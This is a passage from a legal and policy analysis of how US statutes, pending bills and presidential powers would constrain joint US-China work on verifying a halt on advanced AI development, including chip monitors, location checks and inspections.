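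Under the CHIPS Act conditions, the venture would not be expanding manufacturing in China if it only designed the chip and paid an existing factory to make it, but a new factory in Shanghai would count as an expansion. The exception for legacy chips would probably not help if the factory made only these monitors, because so many would go to American data centres that the factory would fall short of the 85 per cent threshold. The partners could avoid this problem by having the chips made in a third country, or in an existing factory in the United States or China.

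The research condition is more serious. The Chinese partner is a foreign entity of concern because it is a Chinese company, and GlobalFoundries would be doing joint research with it. If GlobalFoundries also shared its manufacturing know-how, that could count as technology licensing. It would have to repay its award unless the chip fell outside Commerce's list of sensitive technologies, as an ordinary 28-nanometre chip may well do. Commerce's rule covers electronics in one category of the export list, and chips that mainly perform encryption usually come under another, although extra protection against radiation or physical attack could change that. With up to $1.5 billion at stake, the company would want Commerce to confirm in writing first that the chip was not on its list. The venture might also need an export licence for the chip's design, and federal agencies might not be able to buy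 the chip.

Now suppose the two companies sign a research contract instead of setting up a joint company. Each pays its own engineers, neither buys shares in the other, and both may use the design. The Treasury rule would not normally apply, because neither company has made an investment. They would still have to make sure that the contract did not amount to a joint venture, as it might if they shared profits and management. The COINS Act lets the Treasury extend the rule to other kinds of transaction that contribute to a listed country's military or surveillance capabilities, but it must consult Congress and the public first.

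The contract would leave GlobalFoundries' CHIPS problem almost unchanged. The work would count as joint research even without shared ownership, so Commerce could still recover the whole award. The company could avoid this by limiting the work to a public technical standard that engineers from both sides help write, and then making its own version of the chip.

Neither the Treasury rule nor the CHIPS conditions would prevent an American company without a CHIPS award, such as Nvidia, from signing the same research contract. If it formed a joint venture, only the Treasury rule would apply. The simplest arrangement under these laws is therefore a contract between two companies that own nothing together, where the American partner never took a factory subsidy. That would rule out most of the large American chip manufacturers, but not the designers.

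### How much of a halt agreement these laws touch

Most acts under a halt agreement involve no investment or joint product development, so the outbound investment rules and the CHIPS conditions barely affect them. Examples include visits by Chinese inspectors to a data centre, exchanges of chip registers between the two governments, and incident reports between officials. A government agency can also design a monitor with Chinese engineers without breaking the CHIPS conditions, because these bind subsidised companies. Other laws restrict several of these acts.

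Where the laws do apply, officials could often permit the work. If both governments had asked two companies to build the monitors, the Treasury Secretary would have a strong case for granting a national interest exemption. Executive Order 14105 also exempts official US government business, including work by its contractors, so a company that built monitors under a federal contract might not need the Secretary's exemption while the current rule is in force. It is less clear what Commerce could do about joint research on a technology it had already classed as sensitive. It could narrow its definition of sensitive technologies, but the statute gives it no general waiver.

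The investment limits would also partly support a halt. If China agreed to stop training more powerful models, Americans would have no reason to fund Chinese companies that wanted to continue. But the investment limits would not match the agreement's. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, no new Chinese model could lawfully reach the current rule's general threshold of 10²⁵. American investors could therefore fund many Chinese AI companies after notifying the Treasury, as long as the companies had no banned purpose and were not on a list. Under the October proposal, they could fund none, including companies whose small models the agreement expressly allowed and companies that used AI to detect violations.

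Beijing might reasonably object to that, and might ask for access to American capital as one of its conditions for a halt. Before the COINS Act, a President could have offered to end the investment programme altogether. The Treasury can still offer substantial concessions, because the act lets it set the technical definitions and exempt particular transactions. But a later Treasury Secretary could tighten the definitions again, and Chinese negotiators would know that. Rhodium Group reads the October proposal as a sign that competition with China will firmly limit Trump's willingness to make deals. Bessent's department issued the proposal less than three weeks before his New York speech on AI cooperation.

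## Bills that would widen the bars

Congress could also add restrictions while American and Chinese officials were still negotiating. Members of the Congress that ends on 3 January 2027 have proposed several, some aimed at researchers and others at chips. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, but its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### The SAFE Research Act

In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, tried to write much stricter limits on university research with China into law by offering the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the House version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would have barred any agency that funds outside research from supporting a university scientist with ties to a "hostile foreign entity". The ban would have covered all science, technology, engineering and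 mathematics.

The act applied to "covered individuals", a term from an earlier law for people who contribute substantially to a project and whom the agency designates, usually the lead scientists. An affiliation could be almost any agreement, research partnership or teaching relationship, including a guest professorship. The act also counted the affiliations of a scientist's collaborators. These were people at institutions in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea with whom the scientist had done joint research, written a paper or shared a grant in the previous five years. They also included graduate students and postdoctoral researchers the scientist had formally advised in that period.

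An organisation in one of the four countries counted as hostile if it was on any of twelve US government lists. It also counted if it was subject to its government's "jurisdiction or influence" and supported certain functions, such as developing critical or dual-use technologies. Every Chinese university is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, so one with a strong AI department could count as hostile without being on a list. An organisation that had taken part in a foreign talent programme in the past ten years also counted. The CHIPS and Science Act requires such a programme to be "malign", but this definition did not.

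The act would have barred agencies from funding a scientist if the scientist or a collaborator had a hostile affiliation at the time of the application or in the five years before it. It would have excused affiliations that ended within 90 days of enactment. An American with a visiting post in Beijing could therefore have resigned in time, but would still have been ineligible if a Chinese co-author kept a hostile affiliation. Read literally, the act would have disqualified a professor whose recent doctoral student had gone home to work at a listed university.

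Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of travel to the four countries, along with conferences, gifts and collaborators there. For five years after an award ended, they would have needed written permission to share unpublished results or expertise from it with a hostile entity. The Pentagon would have been barred from giving any money to a university that kept a research or teaching partnership with such an entity, even if the partnership had no connection to the Pentagon.

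The act would have let agency heads and assistant secretaries waive the funding bans case by case for national security reasons, as long as they told Congress within 30 days after the award. A waiver would have been easier than certification under the Wolf Amendment. Still, the act would have made private funding much less useful for joint research on verification. A computer scientist who used a foundation's grant to design a monitor with a hostile Chinese laboratory would have needed a waiver for every federal award over the next five years.

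Moolenaar argued that universities should never be a "pipeline" for the Chinese military and cited his committee's reports on Pentagon-funded papers, joint institutes and Chinese graduate students (Zhang, 2025, *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties*). The act addressed a gap in the Pentagon's existing funding limit, which does not cover a professor's separate projects with listed universities.

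The Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities replied in a joint letter that the act's "enormously broad definitions" would force universities to cut ties with many foreign institutions. They added that reviewing projects one by one lets Americans work with China in fields where China is ahead, and that agencies were losing the staff who would enforce the new rules. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in the CHIPS and Science Act. The Asian American Scholar Forum feared biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent.

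The text supports the complaint about definitions. The associations' claim that existing disclosure rules "are working" is weaker, because NASA later found false certifications at Arizona State University.

The House passed its defence bill with the act included, largely along party lines. The Senate's version did not contain it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. They kept the narrower limit on Pentagon funding, which AAU had supported (Agarwal 2025, *House Passes FY26 NDAA*). Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credits a campaign for the omission, including a letter from more than 750 scholars and researchers.

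Congress has not enacted the act since, but the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum and the NSF's planned ban also rely on government lists. Neither goes as far as disqualifying a scientist because of a former student's new job. Moolenaar or an ally could offer the act again with any later defence bill.

### Senator Hawley's decoupling bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a much broader bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's low-cost model sent American technology shares down. It would restrict trade, research and investment. Hawley wanted to cut China off from "American ingenuity", according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

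The trade ban would start 180 days after enactment. It would forbid imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exports of either to China. "Technology" and "intellectual property" cover anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities. The bill's examples include hard drives, memory and cloud services built or used for AI. Violators would face the same penalties as under export law.

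The research ban would apply to American citizens, permanent residents, companies and universities. They could not intentionally do AI research or development in China, or with any Chinese company, university, laboratory or government body. They also could not transfer information about AI research to or from any of these.

After a year, Americans also could not hold a stake in certain Chinese AI organisations or lend to them. The ban would apply only if the organisation also supports military-civil fusion, helps to develop surveillance or is "implicated in human rights abuses", a phrase the bill does not define. It is therefore narrower than the blanket ban on investment that Gupta and Reddie (2025) describe in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*. In two respects it is stricter than the Treasury's current rule, because investors would have to sell what they already owned and the bill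 has no exception for publicly traded shares.

A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would lose any federal licence, contract or grant, and could not get federal grants or loans for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses. The bill would add the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, so a permanent resident convicted of it could be deported.

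The research ban would almost certainly cover joint safety and verification work. The bill's definition of AI includes any automated system or software that uses computation for any of several purposes, one of which is to "collect data or observations". Gupta and Reddie point out that this covers all existing software. A power meter with a simple program would count as AI, so American engineers who designed one with Chinese engineers would break the law, even if the meter's only purpose was to enforce a halt.

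The bill makes no exception for safety research or published work. An American who emailed a published paper on detecting deception in AI models to a colleague at Tsinghua would be sending information about AI research directly to a Chinese university. Because the ban covers transfers in both directions, it might also apply to an American who helped a Chinese laboratory pass on a warning about a dangerous model. A company's declaration of how it trained its model would be research information, though a bare list of chips and their locations is less clearly so.

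The bill also has no exception for agreements between governments, and it lets no official waive the research ban. The trade section mentions licences when it sets out penalties, but does not expressly let the Commerce Department grant any. Government lawyers could argue that the research ban does not bind federal agencies, since the definition of a "United States person" does not name the government. But most of the officials who would do the work are US citizens, so the ban could still bind them as individuals. An American company asked to explain its training runs to Chinese inspectors could not use the lawyers' argument at all.

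Gupta and Reddie's main concern is American industry. PyTorch, the most widely used software library for building neural networks, contains code from Chinese contributors, so American companies could hardly avoid importing Chinese AI technology. Gupta and Reddie also report that 19 per cent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese papers have an American one. Both shares count the same joint papers, and the American share is higher because Americans publish fewer AI papers in total. The figures therefore do not support Gupta and Reddie's inference that Americans seek out these partnerships more often.

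The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill tracker PolicySoup still showed it there in July 2026. Gupta and Reddie thought Congress was unlikely to pass it without heavy changes. It will probably lapse in January, but its clauses could still reappear in a defence bill.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The House passed its NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). House leaders arranged to attach a voter eligibility bill to the text they sent to the Senate. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by 18 votes to 9 in June, but on 14 July a motion to start debate on that version got only 50 of the 60 votes needed.

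The full Senate had apparently not passed a version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the committee's. Each chamber must pass a bill before a formal conference. In some recent years, senior members have instead agreed on a final text informally and put it to both chambers.

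Taiwan, AI and supply chains dominated the China provisions in both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). The Senate's bill contains several export control measures on chips. In the House, Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed an amendment requiring licences for exports of certain chips. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists 37 sponsors for the amendment, including Moolenaar and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Members submitted it, along with many other proposals, to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor.

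A less prominent House amendment, proposed by the Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, would bar the Pentagon from contracting with providers that give organisations in countries of concern advance notice of cybersecurity flaws (House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*). Software companies sometimes warn security firms about a flaw before publishing it, so that customers can protect themselves. Under such a rule, an American company could lose its Pentagon business if it found a flaw in a jointly used monitoring device and told its Chinese counterpart first. An incident channel between the two governments would avoid the problem only if officials, not contractors, passed on the warnings.

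Pressure for chip controls grew in November after allegations about Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a partner company that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Republicans wanted to add new limits to the defence bill and House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for them. Members of Congress were pressing for at least four bills.

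| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a halt agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Congress might block chips that a President had offered China in return for a halt |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track where advanced AI chips are | Inspectors could check declarations against the location data, if Washington shared it |
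| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment for China | China might have fewer new chips to monitor, but another restriction it wanted lifted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad | Fewer Chinese training runs would take place in third countries, where inspectors might have no access |

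The administration seemed less eager for new statutes. Treasury Secretary Bessent said of the AI chip curbs, "We just need them enforced" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). Three days later the Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres took effect, doing part of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said in early December that the Senate's defence bill already contained his "SI Overwatch" measure and export control proposals from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts. He urged the Senate to pass them without delay, citing a Banking Committee hearing on 3 December at which Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified.

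Banks also said that more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that when the survey asked directly about strict limits on those sales, 57 per cent were in favour and 36 per cent against. A higher share, 64 per cent, supported the broader statement that chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

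Inclusion in the Senate's bill does not guarantee that a measure will become law. The Senate's 2025 defence bill contained another Banks measure, which would have required chip companies to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China, but negotiators dropped it.

### How location checks could help

Of the four bills, only the Chip Security Act might directly help verification. Inspectors checking the chip registers in MIRI's draft treaty would need to know whether registered chips had moved to a secret site. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in 2025, so it is probably the Cotton proposal that Banks mentioned.

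The simplest way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

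A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The check would not show which building the chip was in or what it was calculating, so inspectors would still need the gateways, meters and visits. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key that the chip uses to answer.

The act was written to stop smuggling, so it applies to chips that American companies export. A halt agreement would also have to cover the chips in American data centres and those that Huawei makes. American companies and the Commerce Department would hold the location data, and China would have no obvious reason to trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had hidden tracking functions, and pointed to calls in Congress for such features. Beijing would be more likely to accept location checks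 if its own engineers had examined them and if the checks also applied to chips in American data centres. The act would still give manufacturers a reason to build and test the technology before an agreement required it.

### Notice before a science agreement

An earlier bill would have required the State Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before making, renewing or extending a science and technology agreement with China. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced it in 2023, while the department was deciding whether to renew the 1979 science agreement. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

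Such a law would have given opponents a month to organise against a plan for joint research on monitors, and perhaps to write a rider blocking its funding, though it would not have let Congress veto an agreement by staying silent.

### Seventeen senators ask for an agreement

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for almost the opposite of what these bills would do. Their letter, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, called for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. The senators wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways to verify compliance, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators compared the task with nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union.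 Five days earlier, House Democrats including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera had asked for sustained talks on AI safety.

Senate Democrats were also pushing for tighter chip controls. On the day of the letter, their leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference with Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim about the summit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer wanted Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Warren had also signed Van Hollen's letter. A senator can consistently support both the letter and tighter chip controls, since a country can limit its rival's chips while negotiating limits on how both sides use theirs. But China would probably ask for chips in return for a halt, and a statute like the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for the United States to promise them.

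The letter asks Trump to negotiate and Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards, but it has no legal force. None of the bills above would authorise joint verification or exempt it from existing law. Van Hollen is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that drafts the budgets of NASA and OSTP, and could also press for its next spending bill to include an exception to the Wolf Amendment for work on AI verification.

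## Whether the President can set the bars aside alone

A President could start work on a halt agreement without waiting for Congress if the restrictions did not bind the executive branch. The Obama administration took that position on the Wolf Amendment in 2011, soon after it became law. The resulting dispute was over about $3,500, and no court ruled on it.

### Five days of meetings

The rider took effect on 15 April 2011. On 6 May OSTP's director, John Holdren, and China's science minister, Wan Gang, co-chaired a meeting in Washington on innovation policy, as Physics Today's *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China* reported. The US aimed in part to persuade China to drop discriminatory rules on procurement and intellectual property. OSTP gave a dinner for Chinese officials on 8 May. Over the next two days Holdren spoke about climate science and other subjects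 at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a larger meeting run by the Treasury and State Departments.

OSTP calculated that the meetings had cost about $3,500, including the dinner and the time of nine staff. The figure comes from Armstrong (2011), *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, testimony by a lawyer at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Frank Wolf called the meetings a "blatant disregard for the law" and asked the GAO for a legal opinion on 11 May.

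### The Justice Department's argument

OSTP consulted the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that tells the executive branch what the law means. The office gave its full reasoning on 19 September in *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011).

Its lawyers cited long practice and the President's constitutional powers to make treaties, appoint ambassadors and receive foreign ones. They concluded that only the President may conduct diplomacy for the United States, and therefore decides when to negotiate, about what and through whom. *Exclusive Presidential Power to Select Diplomatic Agents* (Chesney 2011) drew attention to the power to choose negotiators, because the rider barred only one office, OSTP, from talks with China. The lawyers argued that this choice matters in itself, because the 1979 science agreement names OSTP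 as the American coordinator and because sending a prominent scientist like Holdren showed Beijing that the President took the subject seriously.

The lawyers also held that Congress could not forbid spending on briefing papers, flights, interpreters and meeting rooms, because negotiators need them. They extended this to small gifts and meals for Chinese delegations.

The lawyers argued that Congress's control of spending did not settle the matter. They accepted that Congress may refuse to appropriate money, but argued that once it has funded an office's general work, it may not attach a condition that takes over a power belonging to the President. They cited Justice Byron White, who had rejected the idea that Congress could weaken the pardon power by refusing to pay for pen and paper.

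The office did not declare the whole rider invalid. Congress could still forbid work that was not diplomatic, including most work to carry out an agreement after negotiations ended. For example, if OSTP and China had agreed on energy efficiency targets, Congress could stop OSTP from paying to take part in a conference where American businesses worked out how to meet them.

Much of the support for this argument came from the executive branch's own veto messages, signing statements and earlier opinions. The main precedent was the Justice Department's *Legislation Prohibiting Spending for Delegations to U.N. Agencies* (2009), which rejected a ban on paying for delegations to UN bodies chaired by state sponsors of terrorism. Congress also created OSTP by statute in 1976, so it presumably has some say in what the office does. On the other hand, if Congress could exclude one office from diplomacy,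 it could exclude others until the President had no suitable negotiator left.

### The GAO's answer

In an opinion of 11 October (B-321982), the GAO considered the narrower question of whether the rider's wording covered the meetings. It found that OSTP had plainly coordinated with China bilaterally. No later law had authorised the meetings, and OSTP did not deny that the wording covered them.

The GAO refused to decide whether the rider was constitutional. It treats a law that Congress has passed and the President has signed as valid until a federal court rules otherwise, and no court had considered the rider.

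GAO also found a breach of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available. Congress had made no money available for bilateral work with China, so any spending on that work breached the Act (GAO, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2011).

The two opinions conflict less than they seem to. The GAO did not hold that the rider was constitutional, and the Justice Department did not argue that the meetings fell outside its wording. If the Justice Department was right about the Constitution, the ban did not apply to diplomacy, so OSTP could use its ordinary budget for the meetings and did not breach the Antideficiency Act.

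### What the meetings cost OSTP

OSTP followed the Justice Department's advice. OSTP spokesman Rick Weiss said the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions take precedence, according to NASA Watch's *Hearing*. Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", SpaceNews reported, but the department would have had to act against an official for following its own advice. A wilful breach of the Antideficiency Act is a crime, though prosecutors have apparently never brought a case under the Act.

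At a House hearing on 2 November, Holdren said he had sought legal advice because the exchanges were important to diplomacy with China and had "value to the country" (The Washington Times, 2011). Dana Rohrabacher, the subcommittee's chairman, called technology talks with China "not just naive but dangerous" and said that OSTP had by then reported the violation, as the act requires (U.S. Congress, 2011).

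For fiscal year 2012, Congress cut OSTP's budget by about a third, to $4.5 million, which was a more effective response than prosecution. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* had warned of a cut. Congress was cutting many budgets that year, so the talks may not explain all of it. The same spending law renewed the rider and added the certification route. The Justice Department's reasoning did not protect OSTP from budget cuts, because it applied only to money that Congress had already provided.

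### What the Constitution gives each side

The Constitution gives Congress control over spending and the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Export controls and investment limits rest mainly on the commerce power, while riders and grant conditions rest on the spending power. The Constitution is less explicit about the President's powers over diplomacy. It mentions treaties and ambassadors but not who decides which officials may attend a meeting on innovation policy.

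Courts usually approach such conflicts through a 1952 case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. In a separate opinion that later courts adopted, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the President's power is at its greatest.
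- If Congress has said nothing, the two branches may share the power, and the outcome depends on circumstances.
- If Congress has forbidden the act, the President can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the President alone, so that Congress may not legislate against its use.

Holdren's meetings belonged in the last group, because the rider forbade them. The President is in a stronger position if the Treasury leads the talks, since no statute forbids it to discuss AI with China. The President's position is strongest when the Commerce Department licenses a chip export under a power that Congress gave it. If an official handed over the same chip's design without a required licence, the President would have to show that Congress has no power to control the export, which the commerce clause makes nearly impossible.

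The Supreme Court let a President defy a foreign affairs statute for the first time in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A 2002 law let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department refused to comply, because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court held that the President alone decides which governments and territorial claims the country recognises, and that Congress could not make the State Department contradict that decision.

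The government had also asked for a ruling that the President has exclusive power over all diplomatic relations. The majority declined to endorse a power that broad and stressed that Congress keeps its ordinary checks in foreign affairs. It did say in passing that the President has the sole power to negotiate treaties. That remark supports the Justice Department's view of negotiations, but it does not settle whether Congress may bar a particular office from them, or do so through a spending law.

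The executive branch has held this view since. Under the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's *Statutory Restrictions on the PLO's Washington Office* (2018) concluded that a 1987 statute could not stop the Palestine Liberation Organization from conducting diplomatic activities in Washington that the Secretary of State wanted to allow. Administrations of both parties have claimed the power that OSTP relied on, and a future President's lawyers would very probably claim it again.

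### Why no court ruled

A federal court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury. Taxpayers who object to how the government spends money usually don't qualify, and the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress generally can't sue over executive action that weakens Congress's power. Wolf therefore probably couldn't have sued over the dinner. Menachem Zivotofsky, the boy in the passport case, could sue because the statute gave him a personal right to the entry he wanted, but the rider gives nobody a right to keep OSTP away from Chinese officials.

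A chamber of Congress might have a better chance. In 2020 an appeals court let the House sue over money that President Trump had moved to a border wall, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2021, after the dispute had ended. Judges may also call a dispute political and leave it to the other branches. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right.

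Verification would produce more people who could sue, because a data centre owner forced to admit inspectors, or a company that lost a federal contract over a Huawei monitor, would have a concrete injury. The issue could also reach court through a criminal case. An engineer who gave China controlled designs at an official's request might have a defence, but prosecutors under a later President could still bring charges within the statute of limitations. Company lawyers would want a licence rather than an assurance that the President's lawyers thought the statute unconstitutional.

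### Where diplomacy ends

The 2011 opinion protects talks and incident alerts best. When an official from one country warns a counterpart in the other about a dangerous AI model, the two governments are communicating, and the cost of interpreters and briefing papers is part of that communication. An exchange of testing practices between officials could also qualify, because the Justice Department described the 2011 innovation talks partly as a forum for sharing best practices and still treated them as diplomacy.

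The opinion also covers a small part of what verification would involve. A group of American and Chinese experts from business and universities advised the innovation talks, and its tasks included "on the ground" monitoring of whether the two sides kept their commitments. The Justice Department held that OSTP staff could support the group to the extent that the group supplied information for the talks. It also held that OSTP could study how well an existing agreement was working in order to prepare for the next negotiation.

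A President's lawyers might argue that this exception covers inspections, since inspectors also find out whether the other side complies. That argument would be reasonable for a single visit to help negotiators decide what was feasible. It would be much weaker for inspectors who worked at a data centre every day and had to approve each training run, because they would be carrying out an agreement, and the opinion says Congress may restrict that.

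The President could receive Chinese inspectors as diplomats, and the Justice Department reads the power to receive diplomats as covering every diplomatic agent a foreign government sends. That power might override a statute that kept the inspectors out of the country, but it would not clearly let them into the computer hall at Lawrence Livermore. Department lawyers have argued since 1995 that Congress may not choose where diplomacy happens, but the inspectors would be counting computers rather than negotiating, and the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for federal property.

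Joint research is further from diplomacy, because American and Chinese engineers who design a chip monitor together are making a product, even if a negotiator asked for it. Buying the monitors is ordinary government spending, so a President would have little constitutional ground for ignoring the procurement bans. Sending technology to China is foreign commerce, and Congress would keep its power over which technology may leave the country even if a chip company's engineer joined the talks as part of the American delegation.

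### Why an executive agreement does not help

The President could instead sign a halt agreement with China and argue that it overrides the older restrictions. An agreement that the President makes without the Senate's consent or a vote of both chambers is called a sole executive agreement. It can bind the United States towards the other country, but in domestic law it does not normally override an existing statute.

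The Constitution names itself, federal statutes and treaties as the supreme law of the land, but not executive agreements. Courts have still let some executive agreements override state laws. If these agreements could also override federal statutes, a President and a foreign leader could together repeal an act of Congress.

The best-known case concerns a 1948 executive agreement in which Canada agreed to allow exports of seed potatoes to the United States only for planting, so that they would not compete with American potatoes as food. The US government sued a Virginia importer, Guy W. Capps, Inc., whose seed potatoes had ended up in grocery shops. A federal appeals court ruled against the government in 1953, partly because the President had not followed the procedure Congress had already set for limiting farm imports. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds and left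 open the question about executive agreements.

Presidents have done better in court where Congress had accepted similar agreements before. To free the American hostages in Tehran in 1981, the United States agreed to move American companies' claims against Iran from its own courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, relying on related statutes and on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. Congress has no comparable record of accepting joint technical work with China and has voted against it for fifteen years.

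OSTP's defence in 2011 fits this pattern. OSTP pointed out that the 1979 science agreement, an executive agreement, made it responsible for cooperation with China. But the Justice Department used the agreement only to show why the President might choose Holdren as a negotiator, and did not claim that the agreement overrode the rider.

A sole executive agreement could still do a good deal where Congress has left officials some discretion. The President could promise that the Commerce Department would license particular monitors, that the Treasury would exempt the companies building them from the investment rules, and that the Energy Secretary would seek waivers for named inspectors. But each official would have to make any findings the statute requires, so the President could not promise that an official would certify "no risk" when there plainly was a risk.

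### OSTP and the Treasury's talks

The present talks have mostly avoided the problem because they are led by the Treasury, which the rider does not cover. Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the alert system as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and that Greer said chip controls were excluded. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in person in Shenzhen. Talking directly with a foreign leader is what the Constitution most clearly leaves to a President.

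OSTP's current director, Michael Kratsios, has been close to these talks. Before the September meeting, a Reuters report by Chen quoted a source as saying that Kratsios and China's science minister could attend. *A Closer Look at Who's in the U.S. Delegation to China* lists Kratsios among the officials who travelled to China with Trump. Neither the White House nor the Treasury appears to have commented publicly on what the rider would mean for the dialogue.

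If OSTP staff joined the Treasury's team, the office could certify the meeting to Congress 30 days ahead or rely on the 2011 opinion and skip certification. The Justice Department would probably support skipping certification for a discussion between officials. If a member of Congress asked, the GAO would probably find a breach again, because the current rider still covers OSTP's bilateral work and certification gives the office a lawful alternative.

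Kratsios is also an Assistant to the President (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Another White House budget could perhaps pay for the trip, since the rider restricts only money from the act that contains it. But the rider would still apply to OSTP employees who prepared the papers on OSTP's budget.

The alert channel would be harder to certify than a scheduled meeting, because nobody can give 30 days' notice of an accident. OSTP might try to certify the whole channel in advance, but each certification has to describe the time, place and main participants. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists OSTP among nine American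 bodies that could contribute on advanced AI, none of them clearly in charge of diplomacy with China to reduce AI risks. If an OSTP duty officer answered a Chinese warning without a certification, the officer would be relying on the 2011 opinion.

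## What Congress would have to enact for verification to proceed

The President's power over diplomacy may cover an official who answers a Chinese warning by telephone, but it doesn't cover a Chinese inspector who installs a monitor in an American company's building or the engineers who designed the monitor. The statutory restrictions apply to them in full, and several may apply to the same visit.

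### One inspection in Texas

In a hypothetical inspection in March 2028, two American and two Chinese engineers, all civilian officials, visit a commercial data centre in Texas. They are there under a political understanding that neither house of Congress has voted on. The data centre's owner trains models there and also rents computers to a civilian federal agency. The team attaches a network gateway that engineers from both countries designed and built together, leaves it running for a week, and sends the same results to Washington and Beijing.

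This example assumes a device whose history triggers every bar. A university used Pentagon money to work on it with a listed Chinese institute. An American chip maker that had taken a CHIPS Act subsidy formed a joint venture with a Chinese company to develop the device's secure chip. Huawei helped with the network design, and SMIC made one of the processors. OSTP staff planned the visit.

| Bar | What it catches in this case | Route past it |
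|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | OSTP's planning with Chinese officials | Multilateral form, or expiry if Congress drops the rider; certification would probably fail |
| Pentagon limit on university research | The university's work with the listed institute | Expiry in September 2027 unless Congress extends it; a waiver before then |
| White House budget office's proposed grant rule, if in force | Any federally funded research with the Chinese side | Exception by statute or by a political appointee |
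| CHIPS Act research condition | The subsidised chip maker's work with its partner | Commerce's confirmation that the chip is not sensitive; otherwise new law |
| Outbound investment rules | The joint venture, if its product is prohibited | National interest exemption |
| Export controls on technology | Unpublished details of the gateway and the servers | Licence, or publication of the gateway's design |
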